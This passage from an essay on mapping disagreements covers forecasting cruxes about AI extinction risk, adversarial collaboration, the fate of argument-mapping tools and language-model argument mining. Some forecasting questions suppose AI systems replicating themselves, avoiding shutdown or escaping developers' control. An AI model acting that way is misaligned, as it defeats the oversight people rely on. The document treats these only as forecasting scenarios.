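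The strongest crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues give the answers of a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.20%. He would raise that to 0.22% if such a group reached that conclusion and lower it to 0.196% if none did. Yael started at 22.9% and would move to 30.5% or 19.4% in the same two cases.

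If the crux came true, the gap between Blake and Yael would grow from 22.7 points to about 30. If it proved false, the gap would shrink to about 19. Blake gave the crux a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which combine to about 22%, so the expected gap is 21.7 points, a reduction of roughly one point, or 4.6%. Rosenberg and colleagues report 5.35% because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale. Going by her own probabilities, Yael should expect no narrowing, so the expected reduction comes from Blake's belief that METR is less likely to find anything.

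The table shows how five questions would affect the median pair. All but the question about growth concern events by 2030.

| Event | Sceptics' median probability | Concerned median probability | Expected effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group reaches the conclusion above | 1% | 25% | 5% narrower |
| The computing needed for top results in a major AI field falls 100-fold within a month | 2% | 15% | 1% narrower |
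| World output grows by over 15% in some year by 2070 | 2% | 43% | 5% wider |
| The US adopts policies from a list by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy | 15% | 65% | 7% wider |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 3% | 20% | 10% wider |

Information can be expected to push people apart. Riley, a concerned participant, would go from 30% to 15% if the researchers became less worried, and to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic who put the risk at one in a billion, wouldn't move either way, and she thought the researchers were unlikely to change their minds. Combining her forecast with Riley's therefore gives more weight to the outcome that makes Riley more worried, which widens the expected gap. For the METR question, the sceptics' doubts narrow the expected gap, because Yael would be relieved if METR found nothing. So whether a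 crux narrows or widens the gap depends partly on whether it would be good or bad news, and a question that widens the gap may still be well worth discussing.

Individual pairs can also differ a lot from the typical pair. Resolving the METR question would remove about 23% of the disagreement between Riley and another sceptic, Flint. Rapid economic growth would make ten participants more worried, eight less worried and four neither, with both sides of the debate split. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign of dangerous AI to come.

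Several popular topics turned out not to be cruxes. The median member of either group would not have changed their view of extinction risk if US economic growth averaged 4% or more until 2030, or if the government required companies to test AI before release. People can have other reasons to argue about these topics, but those arguments probably won't change many minds about extinction.

Among the questions that would resolve by 2030, the one each group found most informative was about the views of people like themselves. For sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would put extinction risk at 5% or more, and for concerned participants, whether alignment researchers would halve their estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated such a change of mind as a sign that new evidence had appeared. That is reasonable, but it doesn't identify what evidence to look for.

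### How far to trust the numbers

People may not know how they would react to an event. In ten-minute forecasts, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 37% if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. After about an hour's thought on a version of the same question, their median was 17%. Concerned participants often said that particular policies wouldn't change their estimates much, yet some lowered them that spring because policymakers were paying attention to AI risk. The "resonate" step of a double crux conversation has the same weakness, since it relies on people predicting their own reactions.

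Even the strongest crux could be read in different ways. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement asked whether the crux required an AI to start new copies of itself when someone switched one off, or to break into secure computing clusters, which would be much harder. If one person gave the first a high probability and another gave the second a low one, they would appear to disagree about AI when they had only read the question differently.

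*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, makes a more basic objection. It argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance, and that probabilities are not always the best way to express it. If a die has a star on one face and possibly on three others, the chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six. Similarly, someone who says 20% may have good evidence for only 2% and be unable to rule out 60%. Many of the Institute's participants stressed how little confidence they had in their forecasts, so some of the gap between their single numbers may reflect different ways of handling ignorance.

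The study also asked about each crux separately, so it can't show how people would react to several surprises at once. Five cruxes that each close 5% of a gap might close 25% together, or much less if they all depend on the same underlying fact. The Institute's Conditional Trees project uses forecasts from AI experts to build a branching set of questions that would reveal as much as possible about AI risk. Lena's forecast could become a small tree:

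- An AI escapes by 2030 (50%): her estimate rises from 20% to 30%.
  - Its developers regain control (50%): it falls to 10%.
  - They don't (50%): it rises to 50%.
- No AI escapes (50%): her estimate falls to 10%.

Asking only about the escape would miss her largest change of mind. The tree also shows which question is worth asking next, because the question about regaining control matters only if an AI has escaped. But each new branch needs another conditional forecast, which people already find hard to make.

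### What they still disagreed about

The participants' longer-term forecasts explain more of their disagreement than the cruxes that would be resolved by 2030. Both groups expected very capable AI this century and gave similar odds of severe harm over the next thousand years. The concerned group placed most of that risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the centuries. Some sceptics thought that AI would need advanced robotics before it could take control of physical resources, and that a few important tasks would still need humans.

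Many sceptics also thought extinction required a long chain of unlikely events, while several concerned participants thought survival required many things to go right. Soares had made the latter argument against Carlsmith's six premises, so neither side can settle the disagreement by multiplying probabilities more carefully. The sceptics generally expected the world to change slowly, and wanted to see dangerous behaviour before giving much weight to theoretical arguments. The concerned group pointed out that many large mammals died out after humans arrived.

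This is close to what Fogelin called deep disagreement, though both sides accepted that their preferred way of reasoning can fail. They could check which approach works better on nearer-term questions, and some results are already available. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts in 2030. It happened in 2025, so both groups were too cautious, though the experts were less so. You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a September 2025 follow-up, which found that both groups had greatly underestimated near-term progress. Superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to the benchmark results that occurred.

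That record is a good reason to discount the sceptics' forecasts of AI capability, but a weaker reason to discount their forecasts of extinction. The median sceptic already expected very capable AI by 2100 and doubted that it would kill everyone. None of the 2023 study's cruxes was due to resolve by 2026. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can be answered yes early, but it can't be answered no until the deadline passes, and a no would do most to narrow the gap between people like Blake and Yael.

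### Common ground without a common forecast

People can also look for what they already agree on. In April 2025, *AI 2027* predicted that AI would radically transform the world within a decade, with progress speeding up sharply once AI automated AI research. That same month, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* predicted gradual economic change like that from earlier inventions. In November, Kapoor and Narayanan joined three *AI 2027* authors in a statement for the magazine Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

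Kapoor and colleagues agreed that alignment is unsolved and that safety can't depend on training alone. They also agreed that AI should not control critical systems on its own, that developers should be open about their work and accept independent audits, and that governments should be able to track what is happening. They opposed letting AI improve itself without monitoring and supported spreading AI's benefits through the economy.

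The two sides' theories remained far apart. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects six of Kapoor and Narayanan's theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it safely without aligning it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* has a section on why a "middle ground" between the two views is hard to find. But people can support the same audits without a middle ground, whether they expect superintelligence soon and want to catch early signs of it, or expect ordinary technology and want to catch ordinary failures. The statement shows which policies don't depend on whose forecast is right, though not that anyone changed their mind.

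At least one possible crux between them was due to be tested by the end of 2026. According to a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. That period is nearly over, but without a clear criterion for how general the assistant has to be or how often it may fail, the two sides could agree about everything current assistants can do and still disagree about whether the condition has been met.

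### When scientists test rival theories together

Forecasters often wait years for an answer, but scientists can sometimes run the experiment themselves. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted adversarial collaboration to replace the usual round of critique, reply and rejoinder. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, he calls it "a good-faith effort to conduct debates by carrying out joint research." He hoped it would bring science closer to being "a cumulative social product".

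*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that they or their opponents had changed their views, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. None thought the results had favoured their opponent more than themselves, and five thought their opponent should have changed more. These collaborations may have been unusually successful, because nobody who had abandoned one replied.

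They still valued the work. Almost all would do it again, and most thought it better than their other research. One team discovered that its dramatic contradiction of an existing model was partly due to a choice it had made in analysing data. Others learned under what conditions each side's theory held. A record could mark points like these as settled, even though nobody had abandoned a theory. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025) reports two studies with 6,181 people, in which rival researchers tested whether conservatives, or people at both political extremes, are slower to change their beliefs in line with evidence. An earlier version was subtitled "The Answer Depends on the Question".

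Sometimes the theories are not direct rivals. Logie (2023), in *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory*, suggests that competing theories of short-term memory may be meant to explain different things, and that people use different strategies for the same task. *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* praises that adversarial collaboration for making researchers study one another's models closely enough to find the key differences and agree on tests.

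In consciousness research, an agreed test can miss what people care about. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* explains that a theory may need extra assumptions to predict the result of an experiment designed with another theory in mind. Its supporters then have little confidence in the prediction, and can blame the assumptions if it fails. If researchers insist on tests that every theory makes a prediction about, they may also test something peripheral. Yudkowsky and Christiano's bet on the mathematics Olympiad had the same problem.

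In the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *How adversarial collaboration makes better science better scientists* (2024), the neuroscientist Lucia Melloni says her collaboration made progress even though it did not find which brain activity produces consciousness. She says the key is for scientists to agree beforehand that the methods are a fair test and that they will change their minds if the results go against them. She also asks whether people can keep the second promise.

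### Is an explained disagreement progress?

Finding the crux has a poor record of bringing experts to agreement. The Institute's participants had time, pay, moderators and capable opponents, but their median estimates still ended more than a hundredfold apart. Scientists who could run experiments seldom gave up their theories. A database of cruxes therefore seems unlikely to bring specialists to the same probability.

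The usual reply is that knowing why people disagree is progress, which is true if it changes what they do next. Telling the sceptics and the concerned participants that they have different worldviews would be little use if they then stopped looking for evidence. But the Institute's study gave them better questions to investigate. They can spend less time on whether AI will ever become very capable, since both groups think it probably will, and more on whether such systems would develop dangerous goals and how quickly they could act on them.

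An explanation can also show that a decision doesn't depend on the disagreement. One sceptic said that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policy response as a 25% chance. For anyone who accepts that, the gap between the forecasts isn't a crux for the policy. It would still matter to someone choosing between an expensive pause in AI development and a cheaper precaution, because the pause might be justified at 25% but not at 1%.

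## Why were most mapping tools abandoned, and which survived?

The Forecasting Research Institute paid its participants to look for cruxes and gave them moderators. People who build mapping tools have usually had to persuade users who were busy with something else, and most have failed. People who built or studied the tools have described several causes of failure in detail, but nobody has measured how much each one contributed.

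### A promising start at a telephone company

In early 1992, the developers of CM/1, an IBIS program they later sold as QuestMap, gave a two-day workshop at the research arm of NYNEX, an American telephone company. *The paradox of the "practice level" in collaborative design rationale* (Selvin, 2008) gives a frank account of the workshop and what followed. Some colleagues who disagreed had breakthroughs when they found that both their positions were possible answers to a larger question. They left excited and planned to keep building maps together over the company's network.

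The group stopped using the program within months. Some maps attracted few contributions, while others grew so quickly that people had trouble finding where to read or add anything. In some, two sides traded long chains of "yes it is" and "no it isn't". This is a close precedent for a shared record of AI safety arguments, because people were adding to the same maps at different times, mostly without a facilitator. They also worked in one laboratory and had started out keen on the program, advantages that AI safety researchers would lack.

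Small meetings went better, especially when the group checked every item as it went up on the screen. Selvin and a colleague, Maarten Sierhuis, ran hundreds of these sessions across dozens of projects. They also trained several dozen employees in two-day courses, hoping that others would take over. Trainees usually tried mapping in a meeting or two, fell behind the conversation and gave up.

### The work of entering a point

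Buckingham Shum and colleagues describe why keeping up is so hard. Video studies of software designers learning QOC found that a beginner has to juggle four tasks. Suppose someone in a meeting about model weights says, "People will strip out the safeguards in a week and we can't take the weights back, so let's start with a few trusted labs." The mapper has to:

1. Separate the ideas. This remark contains two worries and a proposal.
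2. Classify each idea as a question, an option or a criterion. The proposal is an option, but the worries have to become criteria, such as "the lab can reverse its decision".
3. Name each idea briefly enough to fit in a box and clearly enough for someone who missed the meeting.
4. Link each idea to the rest of the map, which here means assessing every option against both new criteria.

People keep talking while the mapper enters each point. If a group makes three points a minute and the mapper can enter two, the mapper will be 60 points behind after an hour.

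Kim, the consultant who tried Dialogue Mapping at a small gaming company, avoided some of these problems by asking employees to send in their questions before the first meeting. They sent 99. But after an hour he was spending too long moving boxes to make room for new ones, because he had put everything in one map. After tidying up, he had 187 items: 96 questions, 79 ideas and only 12 arguments. His final version had 524 items across 24 maps, and at most 13% were arguments.

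Kim found the maps valuable as a checklist of everything the new software had to do. He also found that people took their colleagues' ideas more seriously when the map showed them without names. But he had mostly recorded questions and possible answers, the easiest parts of IBIS to write down, so his success is weak evidence that people will record the objections and replies that a map of AI safety disputes would need.

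Better software can reduce the time spent moving boxes, but the work of sorting ideas is harder to remove. Buckingham Shum and colleagues point out that separating and classifying ideas is supposed to help people understand a subject better, so the effort is partly the source of the benefit.

### Structure that comes too early

Some people abandon a map because they have to decide things they don't know yet. Shipman and Marshall's *Formality Considered Harmful* (1999) draws on their experience with various interactive systems and traces many unexpected difficulties to users who were unable or unwilling to spell out the structure the software required. It identifies three problems, besides the mental effort of using a notation, that practice alone won't solve.

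People have tacit knowledge, which they use but can't state. A researcher may distrust a safety test because similar tests have misled her before, but not be able to turn that experience into premises.

People may also have to choose a map's structure before they understand the subject. Someone mapping the foom debate in 2008 might have created two answers, "fast" and "slow", and put Hanson under "slow". Those categories would have hidden the dispute over how much of the growth would happen in one place, and people would have filed later arguments under the wrong headings.

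Even a well-structured map may suit only one purpose. Cottier and Shah arranged their diagram to show how beliefs about AI lead to different research agendas. An official drafting a rule on open weights would want many of the same arguments, but sorted by policy.

Shipman and Marshall proposed adding structure gradually. People would begin with ordinary notes, then add labels and links when they had a reason to, perhaps with software suggesting which ones to add. Shipman and Marshall accepted that every computer system needs some formal structure, but wanted designers to ask users for only as much as their task justified.

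Horner and Atwood (2006), in *Design Rationale: The Rationale and the Barriers*, also see value in this approach, but point out that free text is easy to write and hard to search, so if nobody organises it later, the reader has to. Kim reorganised his notes because he needed them for the next meeting, but a volunteer who comments on a public map may never return.

### Who does the work and who benefits

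Jonathan Grudin, who studied why software for groups fails, warned against systems in which some people do the work and others get the benefit. Horner and Atwood describe how such a system can collapse. Readers stop using an old record if finding anything in it takes too much effort, and then designers see no point in adding to it.

Selvin's experience fits Grudin's warning. His clients were happy to have him map their meetings, and demand grew until the company, by then called Bell Atlantic, had to hire an outside firm and train its consultants. But the clients showed little interest in learning to map for themselves.

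Someone writing a record also can't easily know what a future reader will want. Horner and Atwood argue that information becomes relevant only when somebody has a particular problem, which the writer can't foresee. Even a recorded reason for a decision may not apply to a new problem. A lab might have released one model in stages because its testers needed time, but that reason would be of little use to the next team if the new model is a small variation on a tested one.

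Some people have good reasons to leave things out of the record. According to Horner and Atwood, designers may fear that others will use the record against them, companies may want to keep their reasoning from competitors, and employees who bend the official procedure may not want to document it. If an AI lab employee wrote, "We considered testing for another month and decided not to," the note would help the team planning the next release, but also anyone who later sued the lab. Researchers face a milder version. If a researcher publicly names a crux, critics can easily fault her if the evidence goes against her and she doesn't change her mind.

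Horner and Atwood asked why many more papers described systems for recording design rationale than described successes with them. They concluded that less permanent forms of communication would often serve designers better. That advice makes sense for colleagues who can talk to one another, but a newcomer to AI safety has no access to unrecorded conversations from, for example, 2008.

### Did the critics give up too early?

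Compendium's creators thought that mapping tools had struggled because users lacked practice, although critics blamed the notation. In *Facilitated Hypertext for Collective Sensemaking* (2001), Conklin, Selvin and colleagues attributed the failure of many earlier systems to the difficulty of fostering "hypertext literacy" at work, and proposed using a skilled facilitator. Buckingham Shum and colleagues, including Conklin and Selvin, made the case at more length in 2005. They argued that early researchers had relied on small demonstrations and invested too little in teaching people to map. They said that anyone who stops before becoming fluent will find the tool intrusive, much as a beginner gets little pleasure from a musical instrument.

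They also thought slowing a meeting down could be good for it. After a while, people became unhappy if the mapper left out something they had said, because they knew a point on the screen would be harder to ignore when it was time to decide. Challenges felt less personal when people directed them at the map. Novices could get some value from private mapping within days, though most needed longer to map a meeting with confidence.

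Buckingham Shum and colleagues acknowledged that their field evidence was "often anecdotal", and that some people who took the two-day course never used the method at work. Kim's experience supports them. He took Conklin's course, found his first attempts nerve-wracking but useful, and judged the learning curve "not trivial" but "not steep either".

Selvin's later account is less encouraging. Compendium had been downloaded over 3,500 times by the end of 2005 and over 40,000 times by June 2008, but growth in the number of people who could map a live discussion over the same period was, in his words, "somewhere between slow and nonexistent". Software engineers disliked having to act as facilitators, and professional facilitators at the Center for Creative Leadership, which trains managers, found the approach too technical. A good mapper has to be comfortable with both the software and the people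 in the room, and few candidates were.

The defence is right that the skill can be taught, but that doesn't solve the problem of adoption. People gave up early because mapping was hard at first and they had easier ways to get through the meeting. Since the benefits of mapping come with practice, beginners need some other reason to keep using it until then.

By 2008 Selvin was instead trying to have untrained teams of three or four design a mapping exercise and run it for a larger group. He reported that people took to it readily, but he had not yet tried it with software developers. People who enjoy a session also may not go on to use mapping regularly.

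### Money, and what became of the public sites

Some tools also lost their funding. Buckingham Shum and colleagues attribute QuestMap's disappearance to "market pressures" but don't say what these were. Selvin adds that QuestMap's makers saw IBIS mapping as their core market and declined to add the features he and Sierhuis wanted, so the two began developing Compendium in 1998. Their employer later went through several mergers, most of the original team moved on, and the project lost its executive sponsor. Compendium survived because the Open University in Britain took it over and paid for a full-time programmer.

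Public debate sites, by contrast, needed a steady supply of contributors and somebody to pay for the server. Debatepedia opened in the autumn of 2007, within weeks of DebateGraph putting Horn's charts online. Social Media Today's *An article from Debatepedia* (2007) reported the founder's hope that it would become the "Wikipedia of debate". Batchelder (2007), in *Debatepedia*, welcomed it as a resource for student debaters that broke each topic into smaller questions and linked to evidence for both sides. The site had 7,185 article pages by September 2010. WikiIndex, a directory of wikis, now lists it as dead, with no date or explanation. Only invited people could edit the site, which may have left it short of editors, but that is a guess.

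Argüman, which mostly Turkish developers started in 2014, had a very simple notation. A user stated a claim, and others attached premises beginning with "because", "but" or "however". According to WordDisk's *Argüman*, the public site was down as of 2023. The project's code page, *Argüman.org*, lists 39 contributors and still explains how to install the software, but doesn't mention the closure. Anyone can therefore set up a new copy, though it would start without the old site's users.

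| Tool | Began | Size on record | Later state | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuestMap | By 1992, as CM/1 | A few long-term industrial users | No longer sold by 2005 | "Market pressures" |
| Compendium | 1998 | Over 40,000 downloads by June 2008 | Software still developing in 2008, but few new live mappers | Live mapping was too hard for most people |
| Debatepedia | 2007 | 7,185 article pages in 2010 | Listed as dead | None |
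| Argüman | 2014 | 39 contributors to the code | Site down as of 2023 | None |
| Kialo | 2017 | Over 18,000 public debates in July 2023 | Active | Does not apply |

Complicated notation doesn't explain every failure. Debatepedia and Argüman both closed, although Debatepedia's readers saw little more than two columns of text and Argüman's users needed only three linking words.

### Kialo and the classroom

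Kialo is the clearest survivor among the public sites. Its notation is simple, and moderators remove comments that don't make an argument. Its founder, Errikos Pitsos, said in 2018 that he planned to make money by selling the software to companies for internal decisions, but five years later the site still had no revenue. Kialo says a nonprofit funds it entirely, so unlike QuestMap, it hasn't had to find paying customers.

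Pitsos also hoped that a debate with over 2,000 arguments would be so complete that a visitor would struggle to think of a new one. In July 2023, the site had about 720,000 claims in 18,000 debates, an average of only 40 claims per debate. Some debates are much larger, but most are still far from complete, even though the site has survived.

Much of Kialo's recent growth has been in schools. Kialo Edu is a separate, free version in which every discussion is private and teachers can manage their students and give feedback. Kialo says that over a million educators and students use it. Common Sense's *Kialo Edu*, a review for teachers, found it more organised than a discussion board but criticised its "dizzying amount of features, functionality, and menus". Unlike Selvin's trainees, who could abandon a confusing program after one bad meeting, students have to learn Kialo Edu if their teacher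 sets an assignment in it.

Wide use in schools is not strong evidence that students learn more. Kialo says that educators report up to five times as much participation, but this is not a controlled comparison. Kialo Edu's *What Kialo has been up to in 2025 (so far)* (2025) cites a report placing the tool in the fourth and lowest evidence tier of an American education law. That tier is for products that research suggests should help but that have not yet been shown to do so.

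Other mapping programs are also used in teaching, where teachers can require students to make maps. *Software for visual argument analysis* introduces a free version of MindMup that lets several students edit one map at the same time. In *An Accessible and User-Friendly Argument Mapping App*, Surovell (2023) presents another program, Argumentation.io, but says obstacles still keep philosophy teachers from adopting argument mapping.

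### Shorter records and compulsory ones

Software teams still use architecture decision records, partly because they take little effort to write. When the programmer Michael Nygard proposed them in 2011, he recommended writing one or two pages for each important decision, as if talking to a future developer. The writer can explain the reasons in ordinary sentences, which avoids most of the separating, classifying and linking that Selvin's trainees couldn't manage. This fits Shipman and Marshall's advice to ask for only as much structure as the task needs.

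Safety cases have lasted even though they take a lot of work. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. The regulator had to accept an operator's case before the operator could run the installation.

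Many engineers draw these arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. The diagram starts with a claim, such as "the crew can escape a gas fire". The engineer states a strategy for supporting the claim, such as considering each escape route in turn, and breaks the claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence, such as timed drills. This takes at least as much sorting and linking as IBIS does. People will do this much work if they need permission to operate, so the effort of recording arguments can't alone explain why they abandon a notation.

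There is less evidence that safety cases make anyone safer. In a 2011 review, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson found that papers about safety cases mostly gave opinions or explained how to write one, without data on whether the cases worked. She also worried about confirmation bias, because someone whose job is to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. She recommended having engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

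A British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Those involved had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some thirty years, and they missed the danger that destroyed it. This shows that people can complete a compulsory argument without seriously testing its conclusion. It doesn't show whether a different notation would have helped, because the failure was in the people and the process.

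### What the survivors have in common

Several of these practices have survived because someone has to read the records. Regulators have to read safety cases, and teachers who set a Kialo discussion normally have to look at what the class has written. But some records survive without a required reader. Nobody has to read the public debates on Kialo, and many decision records go unread until something goes wrong.

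Immediate usefulness better explains which tools survived. Southern California Edison's staff kept using QuestMap for ten years partly because the maps helped them in meetings they were already holding. Students use Kialo Edu for discussions that are part of the lesson. Operators need a safety case to open a platform. In each case the record is useful immediately, even if nobody reads it later.

Debatepedia is a difficult counterexample to the idea that an immediate use and a curator are enough to keep a mapping tool going. Student debaters could use it to find arguments for their next competition, and a nonprofit looked after it. It also ran on the same software as Wikipedia and did not require readers to learn a notation.

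One difference is that debaters could use Debatepedia without adding anything. A student on Kialo Edu has to contribute to complete the assignment, and an operator has to produce a safety case to get permission. In the last two cases, the people with the immediate need do the writing or pay someone to do it for them. Grudin thought such systems required this match between work and benefit.

The match doesn't explain the survival of public Kialo, which also lets people read without contributing. It has lasted with a patron's money and volunteers who apparently enjoy arguing there. A patron could keep a map of AI safety arguments online in the same way, but would still have to attract specialists. A researcher who publishes an essay gets readers and replies under her own name, and she would gain much less from adding one objection to somebody else's map.

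## Can language models make and maintain the map?

If specialists won't add their arguments to somebody else's map, software could extract them from the essays they already publish. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, can read an essay in seconds and sort its claims without slowing down a meeting. That would remove most of the work that made Selvin's trainees give up. Someone would still have to check the result, and the people best able to do that are usually busy with their own research.

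### From an essay to a map

Researchers call the first part of this job argument mining, the automatic extraction of claims and their links from text. Suppose a new essay on model weights contains this passage: "Critics say anyone can strip out the safeguards. They're right, but people can already download models that are nearly as good, so one more release changes little, at least until the next big jump in capability." To add it to a map, the software has to do five things:

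1. Find the claims. The author holds that users can remove the safeguards, that nearly equal models are already free, and that the release would add little risk. Software might credit the first claim only to the critics, or drop the condition on the last one and make the author sound surer than she is.
2. Merge restatements. "Nearly as good" resembles the existing entry "comparable models are already free to download". Merging them could hide a difference that matters to Ines and Karl, whose dispute depended on how close the free models were.
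3. Label support and attack. The word "but" follows the claim about safeguards, so software might record an objection to that claim. The author is really objecting to the premise that removing safeguards would give malicious users much more help.
4. Attach the source. A link to the passage shows that the author wrote it, but not that it is true.
5. Update the map when a new text appears. If a lab announces a much stronger model, the author's condition no longer holds, and the entry needs a note.

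*Guided Reasoning* (2024) describes an early version of this process. A model states the central issue and lists the reasons for and against. Software then keeps the strongest connections that form a tree. Each argument in a tree attaches at only one place, so an argument that bears on two questions, like the point about power in the open-weights debate, would lose one of its links.

*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a program with more checks. It splits each document into short segments, and a model labels the parts of each argument with Toulmin's terms, such as the claim, the evidence and the warrant that connects them. A second pass tests each warrant and marks it confirmed, modified or rejected. Another check looks for the evidence in the surrounding text and stores the passage so that a reader can open it.

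It is still unclear how often such programs get each step right. Vink and colleagues took the extracted arguments as given and studied what people could do with them. *BCause* (Anastasiou and De Liddo, 2025) describes a discussion site that makes maps from transcripts, but leaves measuring their accuracy to future work. The best models of late 2026 would probably make fewer mistakes than the small 2024 model used for extraction in GroundWork's demonstrations, but they may still make too many.

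A large map gives a model many chances to make mistakes. Horn's 801 arguments form 320,400 possible pairs. Suppose 1,000 of those pairs are linked, and a model finds all of them but also wrongly links 1% of the rest. It will draw about 3,200 false links, so roughly three-quarters of the links on the map will be wrong. Software can avoid many of these errors by comparing only arguments that look similar, but then it may miss an old argument restated in new words, which is the kind of repetition a record should help people notice.

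### Who corrects the software?

In GroundWork, the model can suggest changes to an argument, but only a person can make them. The program keeps the arguments it extracted in one graph, which nobody can alter during an analysis, and the user builds a working argument in another. Mistakes in the extraction therefore stay visible after the user corrects for them. If the user changes something an earlier summary relied on, the program marks the summary as out of date.

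That last feature would help with updating, but only within a fixed collection of documents. Vink and colleagues have not yet designed the program to handle a growing collection, and it has limited support for conditional claims. A map of AI safety arguments would need to handle both.

One of their demonstrations uses six papers on redesigned versions of a cancer drug. The program found sixteen pieces of evidence for the claim that the redesign helps patients and four against it, but twelve of the sixteen came from studies in mice. In the one trial with patients, 27.7% of those given the new drug with an existing treatment responded, compared with 36.0% of those given the existing treatment alone. The case for the drug depended on the premise that results in mice carry over to people. No paper stated this premise, so the program marked it as inferred, and the user could question it directly.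 A good map should make this possible, although the developers chose the example themselves.

Vink and colleagues also showed the program to a data analyst, a business executive, an attorney and an immunologist, in video sessions of about an hour each. All four recognised their own kind of reasoning in it. The attorney pointed out that a Supreme Court ruling outweighs any number of lower court rulings. Labels for support and attack don't capture this difference in weight, so a count of sixteen against four can mislead.

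The analyst had a different worry, about losing the understanding gained from connecting documents by hand, which was "my way of learning to understand those documents". The classroom evidence gives this some support, because the students whose reasoning improved had made the maps themselves. A specialist who receives a finished map may likewise miss what she would have learned by making it. None of the four experts used GroundWork on their own work, so the study can't show whether they would have found the exchange worthwhile.

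BCause is designed to turn live talk into IBIS, which most of Selvin's trainees could not do. It sorts a transcript into issues, positions and arguments, and a moderator corrects the result before it is added to an online discussion. In *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy*, De Liddo, Anastasiou and Buckingham Shum (2026) compared BCause with six other platforms and found that few connect live meetings with written debate in this way. They also held five workshops with 35 people from campaigning and civic organisations, who wanted, among other things, a clearer account of how a discussion had led to its outcome.

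The moderator chooses how many positions BCause should extract for each issue (three to ten), how many arguments it should extract for each position (one to four), and the balance between supporting and opposing arguments. These settings keep a map tidy, but they can distort it. Suppose people at a meeting raised seven objections to a proposal and gave one reason for it. If the moderator asks for two of each, the map will leave out five objections, and the software might invent a second reason. Anyone who missed the meeting would find it hard to tell from the map that the debate was lopsided.

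*ARGSBASE* (Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib, 2026) describes a tool in which language models are meant to invent arguments. One person debates two models while a third moderates and a fourth keeps a running list of agreements, open questions, and claims with their reasons. All twelve paid testers found it easy to use and said it helped them consider several perspectives, and eleven wanted to use something like it again. These results come from a feedback form with no comparison group, so they are evidence that people like the tool, but not that they reason better with it. A researcher could use it to rehearse an argument before publishing, but its maps would be a poor addition to a shared record because most of the arguments would come from models with no opinions to change.

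*Guided Sensemaking* (Bhatia, Parent and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that leaves the arguing to people. One agent, a model with a fixed job, asks a writer questions about gaps in her draft. Another maps the draft as she revises it. When she submits the text, a third adds her claims to the group's map and merges near-duplicates, keeping links to the original posts so that readers can check whether two people made the same point. In the paper's classroom example, a student who finds shared documents confusing has to consider whether the cause is the sharing or the type of document. Bhatia and colleagues have not yet tested the design, and its value depends on how well the merging works.

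### Help without a map

The questions may be useful even if nobody draws a map. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to one of three seven-minute tasks. Some talked with a chatbot that asked what they believed, what they knew and what they only assumed, and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Everyone then discussed a policy by text in groups of three, for example whether police should use live facial recognition.

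A language model graded the 391 discussions with the Discourse Quality Index. Groups that had talked with the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups, so about 62% of them did better than the median video group. They scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than groups whose members had reflected alone. The benefit was concentrated in groups that started with members on both sides, where the advantage over the video groups was 0.38 standard deviations. Groups whose members all started on one side scored about the same whatever they had done beforehand.

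The chatbot seems to have affected when people reconsidered their views more than how much their views changed. After the seven minutes, 30% of those who used it gave a different rating of the policy, compared with 17% of those who watched the video. By the end of the discussion, the total change in opinion was nearly the same in all three conditions.

The same Google model acted as both chatbot and judge, so it may have given higher grades to the style of talk it had encouraged. Li and colleagues compared its grades with those of another Google model and had people check 108 messages, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. A high score on the index also doesn't show that a debate is making progress.

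Still, the method takes little time and is easy to adapt. Before replying to an essay, a researcher could spend seven minutes with a chatbot that asks which premise she rejects and what would change her mind. She and the essay's author would not have to agree on a map first. But the next person to join the dispute would have nothing to read unless the researcher published her answers.

The Habermas Machine, a language model that Google DeepMind adapted to mediate between people, leaves a written statement that people can read later. It takes each person's opinion on a question such as immigration, drafts a statement for the whole group, and revises it in response to criticism. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes a 2023 study with 5,734 UK residents, who preferred its statements to those of human mediators. Their views also moved closer together than in discussions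 without a mediator. But support rose more for majority positions than for minority ones, even though the revised statements mentioned the minority's criticisms.

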